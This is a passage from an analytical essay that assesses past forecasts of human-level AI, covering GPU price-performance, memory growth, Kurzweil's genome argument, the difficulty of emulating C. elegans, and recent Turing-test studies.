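| RTX 5080 | January 2025 | $999 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 360 watts |

That is a ninefold improvement in ten years, or a doubling about every three years. Two cards are a small sample, and adjusting for inflation would make the improvement somewhat larger. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, found a similar doubling time of about two and a half years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. The acceleration that Moravec and Kurzweil expected didn't happen.

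Hardware may have met Moravec's target of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for about $1,000 in the 2020s. At the conversion rate Grace used, this is roughly 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which the RTX 5080 exceeds. The card could reach the target despite slow growth after 2015 because graphics cards were already well ahead of Moravec's curve that year. The Titan X cost 16 cents per billion FLOP/s, compared with the $1 he had projected and the $3 Grace estimated. These figures use peak speeds and exclude the cost of the rest of the computer.

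The card's operations may not be the kind Moravec had in mind, since he was counting the instructions of an ordinary program. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per tick at 5 billion ticks a second, does about 3 × 10¹¹ instructions a second, still 300 times too slow. A graphics card is faster because it applies the same operation to thousands of numbers at once, and it loses most of that advantage on a program that can't work this way. Moravec made the same distinction for Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS for chess and only 1,000 MIPS for anything else.

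A graphics card is much less specialised than a chess chip, and it suits neural networks very well. The RTX 5080 can do about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Many trained networks still work well at that precision, but a detailed simulation of nerve cells might not. So Moravec's speed forecast seems about right if a mind can run as a neural network, and too optimistic if it needs an ordinary program.

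An earlier forecast of his did even better. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he once expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. Two Titan X cards could do that in 2015 for about $2,000, plus the cost of a computer to hold them. His later forecast was for a hundred times as much computation per dollar, still in the 2020s, because he had come to believe computers were improving faster.

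Kurzweil's forecast was further off. In 2009 he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2019. The best cards at about that price in 2019 did roughly 1.3 × 10¹³, over 700 times fewer. The RTX 5080 is still about 180 times too slow. In his 2024 book he lowered his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴, and the card falls short of that by less than a factor of two. Between 2019 and 2025, faster hardware narrowed the gap by a factor of about four, and his lower estimate narrowed it by a factor of a hundred.

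### Memory

A typical new PC in 2026 has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Buttazzo's formula predicts a million gigabytes, between 31,000 and 62,000 times as much. It predicted 16 gigabytes for 2007 and 32 for 2008, so memory is nearly two decades behind the prediction.

Typical PC memory has grown 160-fold to 320-fold in 28 years, from his figure of 100 megabytes in 1998. It has doubled every 3.4 to 3.8 years, instead of every 1.2. Refitted to that pace, his formula implies that a typical PC would have his 5 million gigabytes between 2084 and 2096, a delay of more than half a century due entirely to the slower growth rate.

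One cause is that memory stopped getting much cheaper. A gigabyte cost about $5 in 2012 and about $3 in early 2025, while Buttazzo's line rose 1,800-fold over the same 13 years. A shortage then began as chip makers moved production towards the memory that AI data centres use, and by the end of 2025 the price of ordinary PC memory had more than doubled. A forecast based on smooth exponential growth does not allow for several months of rising prices.

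The other cause is that most people don't need more memory. The amount in a typical PC depends on what buyers want as well as what they can afford, and anyone who wanted 128 gigabytes or more could have installed it. This fits Tuomi's broader complaint that forecasts from Moore's law treat demand as infinite. Buttazzo arguably should have tracked the price of memory instead of the amount in a typical machine. At $3 a gigabyte, 5 million gigabytes cost $15 million, so a rich laboratory could have bought them before the shortage. But at the slow rate prices fell after 2012, that much memory would take centuries to come down to the price of a personal computer.

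Moravec's prediction also fell short on memory. He estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million megabytes (100 terabytes). The RTX 5080 is fast enough by one estimate, but it has only 16 gigabytes of memory, about one six-thousandth of that amount. Buying the rest at early-2025 prices would have cost about $300,000, while he expected the whole machine to cost $1,000.

### Growth that money bought

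The largest machines, by contrast, met Buttazzo's memory requirement several years before 2029, if a cluster counts as a computer. By 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI had built a cluster called Colossus with about 200,000 graphics processors, each with at least 80 gigabytes of memory. Together they hold at least 16 million gigabytes, over three times the requirement. But at roughly $30,000 each, the processors alone cost about $6 billion.

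The program that started the deep-learning boom in image recognition in 2012 trained on two gaming cards that cost about $500 each. Colossus can do about 60 million times as many operations a second as those two cards, but it cost about 6 million times as much. Computing speed per dollar therefore rose only about tenfold, and even that gain depends on Colossus using less precise 16-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, its processors do slightly less arithmetic per dollar than the gaming cards did.

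This comparison exaggerates the role of money, because some organisations in 2012 already owned much bigger computers than two gaming cards, and Nvidia charges data centres far more than it charges gamers. But the general trend supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading AI models had been growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Price-performance that doubles every two and a half years grows only about 1.3-fold a year. The remaining growth, more than threefold a year, had to come from bigger budgets, longer training runs and less precise arithmetic.

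Moravec didn't expect spending on this scale, because he thought nobody would devote a $20 million supercomputer to creating one artificial human when ordinary humans were so cheap. But the same paper gives a reason to do it. A program that has learned something can be copied, so a large computer at the factory could do the learning for thousands of smaller robots. A company that can sell the result to millions of customers can afford a very expensive computer. Grace thought someone would build a human-level AI once the hardware cost about $1 million, and that limit now looks low too.

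This weakens the argument as a way to predict a date, because its second premise is about affordable hardware, and the forecasters took "affordable" to mean $1,000 or the price of a PC. If the buyer can spend $6 billion instead of $1,000, the required price-performance drops by a factor of 6 million, or about 22 doublings. At two and a half years per doubling, the predicted date becomes 56 years earlier. A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain would shift the date by only 25 years.

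A forecaster also cannot simply extrapolate the growth in spending. Prices can keep falling for as long as engineers find improvements, but someone has to pay for bigger machines. If the cost of the largest cluster grew by another factor of 6 million, it would be hundreds of times the annual output of the world economy. Higher spending produced brain-sized hardware much earlier than falling prices alone would have. Eventually, most of the growth in computing power will have to come from cheaper chips again, at the much slower rate.

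### Krauss's 120 years

Krauss measured the gap in energy instead of money. In a 2015 essay, which Sandberg quotes, he claimed that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, over half of all the power humanity used. The brain needs about 10 watts, so the gap is a factor of 10¹², or 40 doublings. Krauss assumed that computation per watt doubles every three years and concluded that computers would need about 120 years to match the brain.

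Krauss didn't say how he estimated the brain's processing, so Sandberg worked backwards. At an average of 25 billionths of a joule per operation, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which is higher than most estimates for the brain. Sandberg's average is probably too high, since he pairs it with a figure of 2.5 terawatts for all the world's computers, nearly as much electricity as the whole world generated. A lower average would make the processing rate implied by Krauss's calculation even higher.

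More typical assumptions give a much lower power requirement. AI Impacts collected published estimates of the brain's computing speed, and their median was 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At the Titan X's efficiency, that speed would take 40 megawatts, which is about as much as a large data centre uses and 250,000 times less than Krauss's figure. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, which would take 40 kilowatts at the Titan X's efficiency and about 6 kilowatts at the RTX 5080's.

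Sandberg also disputed the growth rate, citing the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's finding that the energy needed per operation had halved every 1.57 years. That rate would cut Krauss's 120 years to 63. But Krauss's rate has turned out to be closer. Koomey found that the halving time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, and the two Nvidia cards in the table imply 3.7 years. If Sandberg is right about the size of the gap and Krauss about the pace, a machine that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the brain's 20 watts is about eight doublings in energy efficiency beyond the RTX 5080, which would take 25 to 30 years.

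But a computer that uses a thousand times as much power as a brain can still run the same program, as long as someone pays for the electricity. Krauss's date is when artificial minds would become as energy-efficient as people. That efficiency affects how many of them there could be and how much they would cost, but has little to do with when the first could exist.

Sandberg's main objection is that an AI may not need to do as much computing as a brain. A detailed model of a nerve cell takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond, while a simpler one that Izhikevich designed to produce similar behaviour takes 13. Chips built for a single purpose can save another factor of 10 or 100. The savings are far larger for some tasks. A person needs about an hour to sort a thousand items, and a computer does it in microseconds without imitating nerve cells. Sandberg concludes that the brain's energy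 use proves only that a system that efficient can exist. Other systems might need far less energy or far more to do the same mental work, and people can't say which until they understand intelligence better.

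## Does enough hardware bring the software with it?

A graphics card as fast as a brain still needs a program to run, and most supporters of the information-content argument accept this. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, called brain-sized hardware a necessary but not sufficient condition for human-level intelligence. He expected $1,000 to buy the hardware by 2020 and the software to take until around 2030, so his version of premise 4 was that the software would follow the hardware by about ten years. His critics thought the delay might be far longer, because software doesn't improve the way chips do and because the brain, his model for the software, gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it.

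### Programs don't improve like chips

Kurzweil was answering Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), an essay for Edge, Lanier wrote that he saw no evidence that Moore's law would improve hardware fast enough to overcome the problems of software without unforeseen intellectual advances as well. He wondered whether programs are unwieldy only because people make mistakes, or because software is inherently unwieldy.

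One of his complaints was that few of the most essential algorithms have running times that grow only in proportion to the size of the problem. If the time grows with the square of the size, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem only a thousand times bigger. If the time doubles with every item added, the same computer can handle only 20 more items.

Lanier also compared software to living things. Both have layers, and in every example he knew, a layer that could change quickly couldn't change much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer can quickly write a new applet (a small program that runs in a web page), but it will look much like other applets. He therefore doubted that a neural network could grow with Moore's law until it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system.

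Kurzweil replied that software does improve exponentially, but more slowly than hardware. In 1985, a speech recognition program cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001, one cost $50, had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes of training. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. His own teams of three or four people did in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier, which is roughly consistent with that estimate.

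This growth rate isn't enough to predict when the software will arrive, though. A doubling every six years makes programmers about 28 times as productive in 2030 as in 2001, but nobody knows how productive they would have to be. The formula for the hardware date needs a required capacity N and a present capacity C₀, and there is no agreed figure for either for software. Guessing these figures is also riskier for software, because a thousandfold error in N moves the date by 60 years when the doubling time is six years, compared with 12 years on Buttazzo's memory curve.

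Kurzweil based his date instead on a plan to work out the brain's methods and program them into computers. He thought it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. His main example was Lloyd Watts, who had built software models of more than a dozen regions that process sound. When Watts used them as the first stage of a speech recogniser, the recogniser could pick out one speaker against background noise.

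Kurzweil also pointed out that nobody has to write every part of a complex program by hand. Neural networks and other self-organising methods can behave in subtle ways that their designers didn't predict. This was a good answer to Lanier's argument about layers, because training a network changes millions of numbers without touching the code around them, and networks have since acquired many abilities that nobody programmed. It is a weaker answer to his argument about algorithms, because training also takes computing time.

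### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's plan in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. According to the passage in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argued that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it "is getting harder as we learn more". They called this the complexity brake.

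AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. The software for a human-level AI could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all of these unlikely by 2045. They argued that brain science advances irregularly, through unpredictable discoveries, and that duplicating a brain requires knowing how its parts behave as well as scanning it. They also thought AI research was neither close to the goal nor accelerating.

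Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and scepticism, had described a similar slowdown a year earlier in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He suggested that for some technologies, each further one per cent of improvement might be ten times as hard as the last, though he meant the numbers only as an illustration. If tools double in power every year, each further one per cent takes 3.3 years, so exponentially better tools produce only steady progress. If they double every six years, the rate Kurzweil gives for programmers, it takes 20 years.

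Novella contrasted this with the Human Genome Project, in which the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first, so faster machines finished the job ahead of schedule. Kurzweil often cited the project as proof that people underestimate exponential growth. Novella thought it fit Kurzweil's argument perfectly but was a poor guide to the brain.

The strength of the brake is much harder to estimate. AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves didn't measure how far brain science had to go or how fast it was moving, and that without this nobody can tell whether slow progress will miss a particular date. Later progress also weakened some of the examples. Novella used speech recognition to illustrate diminishing returns, but neural networks cut its error rates sharply over the next few years. Allen and Greaves wrote in 2011 that AI research didn't seem to be accelerating, and the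 deep-learning boom began the next year.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that the brake doesn't matter because people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports Allen and Greaves's answer that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

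### A million lines of code

Kurzweil's main reply to both objections was that the brain is far simpler than it looks. His evidence is the size of the human genome. A base pair, the unit of DNA, can be any of four possibilities, so it holds two bits:

- 3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes (750 million, to be exact)
- 800 million bytes, with the repetition squeezed out = 50 million bytes
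- half of that for the brain = 25 million bytes
- 25 million bytes at 25 bytes a line = 1 million lines of code

Kurzweil's estimate of the genome's compressed size has varied. He gave 23 million bytes in 2001 and 30 to 100 million in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* in 2006. By 2010 he was using 50 million and describing the compression as lossless. Lossless compression to that size seems doubtful, because programs designed to compress DNA get the human genome down only to about 1.6 bits per base pair, or 600 million bytes. Getting near 50 million requires discarding the roughly nine tenths of the genome that seems to mutate without doing harm. But the argument hardly depends on compression, since even the full 800 million bytes would come to 32 million lines of code, about the size of a large operating system.

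The estimate of a million lines of code became notorious in August 2010, after a press report of a talk by Kurzweil. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked the report's version of the argument, particularly the sentence "The design of the brain is in the genome." He replied that the genome contains a set of molecular tools and some rules for when to use them, and that the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He wrote that "The genome is not the program; it's the data," and that the program is the whole process of development.

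Myers illustrated this with RHEB, a small protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. He said Kurzweil would reduce it to about 12 bytes. This is a little unfair, because Kurzweil's compression comes from repetitive stretches of DNA, and a gene for 184 amino acids takes up 138 bytes uncompressed. But Myers was right that you can't learn what RHEB does from either number. Biologists had to find out by experiment that it affects two groups of proteins in opposite ways and so helps to control how cells multiply.

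He also complained that scientists couldn't yet predict how a protein folds from its sequence, and predicted that in 2020 they still wouldn't be able to derive all of a protein's functions from the sequence. The program AlphaFold had largely solved the folding problem for single proteins by the end of 2020, but he was right about the functions.

Kurzweil answered that the report had misrepresented him. He said he had given 2030, not 2020, as the date for reverse engineering the brain, and that he expected researchers to learn about the brain by studying it, not by working it out from the genome. The genome mattered, he argued, only because it limits how much information a brain can contain before it interacts with its environment.

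Most of Kurzweil's correction was fair, and it matches what he wrote in 2001, when he said that the genome specifies processes that start from a good deal of randomness, and that a person's connections later organise themselves to represent the world. But the reporter didn't invent the sentence Myers disliked most. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes Kurzweil writing on a blog that "the design is in the genome", and he had used almost the same words in 2006.

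In Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers addressed Kurzweil's other claim, that the brain consists of a few repeated modules. Kurzweil counted about ten billion copies of one module in the cerebellum and a billion of another in the cortex. Myers agreed that cortical cells fall into recognisable types, but said that each cell has its own shape and connections, and that the genome doesn't specify those differences. An emulation of Kurzweil's own brain would have to include them.

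Novella mostly sided with Myers but found him too harsh. He thought Kurzweil was probably trying to separate the design of a brain from what it has learned, as one separates a computer from its software. Novella didn't think the two could be separated so neatly, because there is no such thing as a brain that hasn't interacted with an environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to develop, the motor system needs practice against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. He also doubted that one can describe the cortex by describing a module and adding "repeat a billion times", since each copy has its own connections to the rest of the brain.

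### What does the genome limit?

Kurzweil's count and Myers's objection are compatible, because the length of a description depends on the machine that reads it. Someone who owns a 32,000-page encyclopaedia can be sent any page as a page number, which takes about 15 bits, while anyone else needs the page's full text. A cell in a womb is like the reader who owns the set. It already contains the machinery that turns genes into proteins, and the proteins then interact through chemistry that the genome doesn't have to describe.

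A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity says how much the choice of machine can matter:

K_computer(brain) ≤ K_cell(brain) + c

- K_cell(brain) is the length of the shortest description from which a cell in its normal surroundings can grow a brain. By Kurzweil's count it is at most 50 million bytes.
- K_computer(brain) is the length of the shortest program that produces the same brain on a computer.
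- c is the length of a program that makes the computer behave like the cell and its surroundings.

Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines of code leaves out c, the information in the cellular machinery and physical laws that turn a genome into a brain, and nobody knows how large c is. He has a reasonable case that it's small. The machinery that reads genes in brain cells is basically the same in liver cells and very similar in yeast, so it probably contains little information specific to brains. The physical laws that govern molecules also fit on a few pages. A program could in principle start with those laws and a typical fertilised egg, then simulate everything that follows.

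But description length does not account for running time. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that tracking every molecule in a brain would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. At that rate, simulating nine months of development takes about 2 × 10⁵⁰ operations, which would take the supercomputer El Capitan roughly 4 × 10²⁴ years. A simulation that needs less computation would have to use shortcuts, and finding those requires the knowledge of proteins and cells that Myers said was missing. A program fast enough to use might therefore be much longer than a million lines.

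The genome limits how much design information people inherit. Natural selection can build up adaptations only in what parents pass on to their children, and nearly all of that is DNA. If the uncompressed genome is 800 million bytes, evolution can't have selected the strength of each of 10¹⁴ synapses separately, so most of the wiring must come from general rules, chance or experience. This limit is the strongest part of Kurzweil's argument, and neither Myers nor Novella refutes it.

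Kurzweil's estimate of 25 million bytes for the brain's design doesn't limit what a brain learns. Landauer estimated that an adult remembers 10⁹ bits, or 125 million bytes, which is five times as much, and the synapses could hold far more. At best, a million lines of code would describe something like a newborn, which would still need an education, as Turing's child program would.

A program's length also doesn't limit how hard it is to find. A 128-bit encryption key takes up only 16 bytes, yet no computer could find it by trying the possibilities one by one. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the human brain. Kurzweil concluded from the 50 million bytes that the brain has "a level of complexity we can handle", but this treats the size of the answer as a measure of the work needed to find it. Programmers can study a working brain instead of searching blindly,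 but the difficulty then depends on how hard brains are to study, which is the issue Allen and Greaves raised.

### The genomic bottleneck

In 2019, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, drew a different lesson from the same mismatch. Many animals can walk or hunt soon after birth, before they have had time to learn much. Their genes must therefore provide useful wiring, but the genome is far too small to list every connection. Zador called this constraint the genomic bottleneck and suggested that it might be an advantage, because a genome that can hold only general rules has to leave out accidental detail. He also criticised AI research for relying so heavily on learning from data when animals are born with much of their ability built in.

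*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the gap in information between the brain's wiring and the genome at six orders of magnitude or more. The gap depends on what one counts. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain's synapse strengths contain less than five orders of magnitude more information than the uncompressed genome, and a little over six more than Kurzweil's 25 million bytes.

*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) concludes that hereditary information is "fundamentally insufficient" to specify a whole nervous system in advance. The numbers alone don't support this, because a short rule could specify every connection in a very large network. The genome is too small only if the connections are largely independent of one another.

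Researchers have tested the idea on artificial networks. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes the basic method, which Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues published in 2024:

1. Train a large network to do a task in the usual way.
2. Give each of its neurons a label, or barcode.
3. Train a much smaller "genomic" network to take the labels of any two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them.
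4. Use the small network to generate all the connections of a new large network, and test that network before it has learned anything.

Two layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million possible connections but only 2,000 labels, and the small network may need just a few thousand numbers of its own. The labels correspond to molecules on the surface of real neurons, which help growing fibres find their targets. In a later version, the small network outputs probabilities for different connection strengths instead of a single strength. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that the large networks can perform their tasks from the start and that the compression helps them generalise.

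Other groups have applied the bottleneck to different parts of the problem. Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only the probabilities of connection between cell types, and got networks with some inborn ability to compute and to control movement. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) compresses the rules by which a network learns, so that a large network can adapt using fairly simple inherited instructions. This approach is closer to Kurzweil's picture, in which the genome provides a process that gets its content from experience.

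*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes a network that learned a long series of tasks, adding modules as it went. The connections in the newest modules were complicated and hard to compress when the network learned them directly, but connections stayed simple throughout when a small network, the "bottleneck", generated them. The paper presents this simplicity as a benefit of the bottleneck. It is partly guaranteed, because the generated connections can't have a longer description than the small network and the labels that produce them. It is more informative that networks with such simple connections can still do the tasks.

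These tests make it more plausible that a compact set of rules could describe a capable newborn brain, but the tasks are tiny compared with what a brain does. The tests also weaken the hope that a short program will take little compute to find, because in Shuvaev's method somebody has to train the full-sized network before the small one can learn to describe it.

### A worm with 302 neurons

Kurzweil and Cannon expected scans of the brain to help supply the software. The best available test of this is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It has only 302 neurons, and its genome is large enough to list all of their connections many times over. In 1986 biologists published a map of its wiring, which shows about 5,000 synapses between neurons, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly from one cell to another.

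According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the map took 15 years to make. The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons on printed images with coloured pens.

Hardware that could simulate a worm's nervous system has been available for about as long as the map of its connections. At Buttazzo's four bytes per connection, 7,600 connections take up 30 kilobytes, and by his formula a typical PC had that much memory in 1984. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that a single chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, enough for six worms. By the reasoning that gave 2029 for people, artificial worms should have arrived in the mid-1980s, but as of 2026 there is no faithful emulation of one.

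Several projects have tried to simulate the worm. Researchers modelled its crawling in 1991, and in 2005 a Japanese project simulated its motor control, using machine learning to fill in values that nobody had measured. OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, simulates the body as well as the neurons. Its model could crawl, but the nervous system sent signals to the body and received none back.

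The most complete model so far is BAAIWorm, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2024. It has 136 of the worm's neurons, with 14 types of ion channel (the pores that let current in and out of a cell), and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm senses its surroundings and zigzags towards food in real time. But the team could check its cell models against measurements from only five neurons, and gave the rest values based on which group they belonged to. It then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one type of behaviour rather than a digital twin of the worm.

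Zanichelli and colleagues list what is missing:

| What a faithful model needs | What researchers have |
|---|---|
| The activity of every neuron | Recordings of about half of them, for minutes at a time |
| How each neuron responds to current | Direct measurements of a few neurons |
| The strength and timing of each synapse | Partial data, with the gaps filled by fitting |
| All the gap junctions | Incomplete maps |
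| Chemical signals that bypass synapses | A list of 461 matches between signalling molecules and receptors, which no simulation uses |
| Wiring and activity from the same animal | Very few combined data sets |

The wiring map has a serious gap because it leaves out the chemical signals that neurons send outside the synapses. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from what the map predicted because of these chemical signals. A model based on the map alone will get some responses wrong, even if the rest of it is fitted well.

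The original map also combined sections from five worms, including a larva and a male. Later maps of single worms show that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much of this variation affects behaviour. It would matter for copying a particular worm, though perhaps not for building a typical one.

The missing information would take up very little space. Schons says that a simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable numbers, so a model of the worm's 302 neurons would have at most about three million. At four bytes each, that's 12 megabytes, less than many phone photographs. But researchers have no way of measuring most of those numbers in a living worm. A forecast based on storage capacity would miss this problem, because a computer can have room for the numbers before anyone knows what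 they are.

One alternative is to train a neural network to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings, without modeling the biology. Simeon and colleagues did this with data from 284 worms, and their networks predicted about 20 seconds ahead. From how the errors shrank as they added data, they estimated that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would predict only neural activity, without a body or any information about what the worm senses.

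Supporters of emulation have some good replies. One is that very few people have worked on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation for any species. Another is that the worm is hard to record. Schons points out that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and that its body bends into shapes no current program can track. He argues that a small animal can be harder to record than a larger one, so the failure with the worm doesn't prove that all emulation is hopeless. Haspel and colleagues have proposed systematically stimulating each of the worm's neurons and recording the effects, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments.

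Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model from the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain. It used very simple neurons and labeled each connection as exciting or inhibiting. When the researchers fed it signals for sugar, its activity roughly matched recordings from real flies, and it also reproduced part of the circuit for grooming. So researchers can sometimes infer a good deal about function from a wiring map. Most of the model's neurons were silent during these tests, though, and it couldn't fly, court or learn. The simulations in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) use a newer map that also covers the nerve cord.

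The human-sized model that ran on 14,000 graphics processors is at the other extreme. Schons explains that the team, at Fudan University in China, guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They also cut the number of synapses to about 600 per neuron, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The model took ten hours to simulate five minutes. It has as many neurons as a person, but nobody claims that it thinks.

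### Copied minds and learned minds

The worm is strong evidence against Cannon's claim in its simple form. An emulation has to reproduce what each neuron does, and a scan of the wiring doesn't show that. When a mind can be copied therefore depends mainly on progress in measuring living brains. Hardware could be ready for decades before those measurements exist, as it has been for the worm.

A machine can learn an ability without copying a brain that has it. An engineer who wants a robot to crawl towards a smell can train a small network to do it without looking at a worm. The network would share one of the worm's abilities but would not be a copy of the worm. The lack of a worm emulation is therefore no evidence that machines can't learn to do what people do. If machines did learn this, it would not bring anyone closer to copying a person.

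Hardware may also contribute more when a mind is learned, since a faster computer can train a bigger network on more examples. But training a program can take far more computation than running it, so a forecaster would have to estimate the computation needed to train a mind, not just N, the number of operations a finished brain performs each second.

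## How have the predicted dates turned out?

Machines have done what Turing predicted in 1950, about a quarter of a century late, and they have passed a basic version of the test Kurzweil set for 2029. Moravec's forecast is harder to judge because it was about cheap hardware as well as ability. Buttazzo gave a date only for a precondition of consciousness, so we can't judge whether he was right about consciousness itself.

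### Turing's five minutes

Turing expected that by about 2000 a machine with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play the imitation game so well that average interrogators would identify it correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. Computers had that much storage by 2000, but no program could play the game that well by then.

The best evidence on the programs comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego. In their first study, a public online test, interrogators judged whether a single conversation partner was human. Jones and Bergen (2023) reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for real people. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22 per cent and narrowly beat the language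 model GPT-3.5. Jones and Bergen (2024) reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* that GPT-4 passed 54 per cent of the time in a controlled version.

Turing's own game is harder for the machine, because the interrogator talks to a person as well and can compare the two. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used this version with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online recruitment site. Each interrogator had up to five minutes to exchange messages with both partners on a split screen, then chose the one who seemed human. Some of the models had instructions to adopt a persona: a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Over 1,023 games, the results were:

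| Program | Interrogators chose the program | Interrogators chose the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

The right-hand column corresponds to Turing's 70 per cent. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa narrowly meet his standard even without the persona, although the undergraduates alone were right 72 to 74 per cent of the time, slightly above his limit. With the persona, GPT-4.5 far exceeded Turing's prediction, since interrogators took it for the human nearly three times as often as they chose the real person.

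Interrogators did not probe very hard in these games. Half the games had eight messages or fewer, and interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they wrote something strange or tried a known trick, such as telling the program to ignore its instructions. But Turing had specified five minutes and an average interrogator, so his prediction came true on his own terms.

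Turing's storage estimate did less well. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up 6.5 × 10¹² bits, about 6,500 times the 10⁹ bits Turing thought would be enough. Somebody might still write a 125-megabyte program that passes his test, so this doesn't prove him wrong. But it does mean that having 10⁹ bits in 2000 was very little help in predicting when a machine would pass.

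Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but in 2026 the idea is still disputed.

### Kurzweil, Moravec and Buttazzo

Kurzweil first claimed in 1999 that an AI would pass a basic Turing test by 2029, an idea many people found preposterous, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*. By 2024 he thought he had been too cautious, because an AI now had to hide some of its abilities to seem human. The 2025 games support this, because interrogators were more often right when they judged a partner human for not knowing something any AI should know.

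If a five-minute game counts, Kurzweil's date was about four years too late. His 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor uses a much harder test, in which three judges interview the machine and three people for two hours each. A model that passes the five-minute game might fail this longer test.

Even if he wins the bet, the calculation behind his date was wrong. The hardware he expected by 2019 was late, and the software came mainly from training on text, not models of brain regions, yet the ability came early.

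Moravec's hardware forecast did better, since a $1,000 graphics card roughly reached his target speed in the 2020s. A common rule of thumb is that a language model does two operations per parameter for each piece of a word. At five pieces a second, LLaMa-3.1-405B needs about 4 × 10¹² operations a second, a twenty-fifth of Moravec's figure for the brain. The card is fast enough, but it has 16 gigabytes of memory, and the model needs about 200 gigabytes even after compression to four bits per parameter, so the machines that can run it are still expensive.

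Conversation is also only part of the general, human-level performance that Moravec predicted. In 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander looked back at AI forecasts and still described artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks) as something nobody had invented. Moravec's decade has three years left. If AGI appears before 2030 but runs in a large data centre, he will have been right about the ability but not about its price.

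Buttazzo's prediction for 2029 is hard to refute for a different reason. He called the memory necessary but not sufficient for self-awareness, so a PC with 5 million gigabytes and no sign of self-awareness wouldn't prove him wrong. A claim that a smaller machine was self-aware wouldn't either, since in his view nobody could check it. Only his forecast of the memory in a typical PC can turn out wrong, and in 2026 a typical PC has less than a hundred-thousandth of that amount.

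### Biological Anchors

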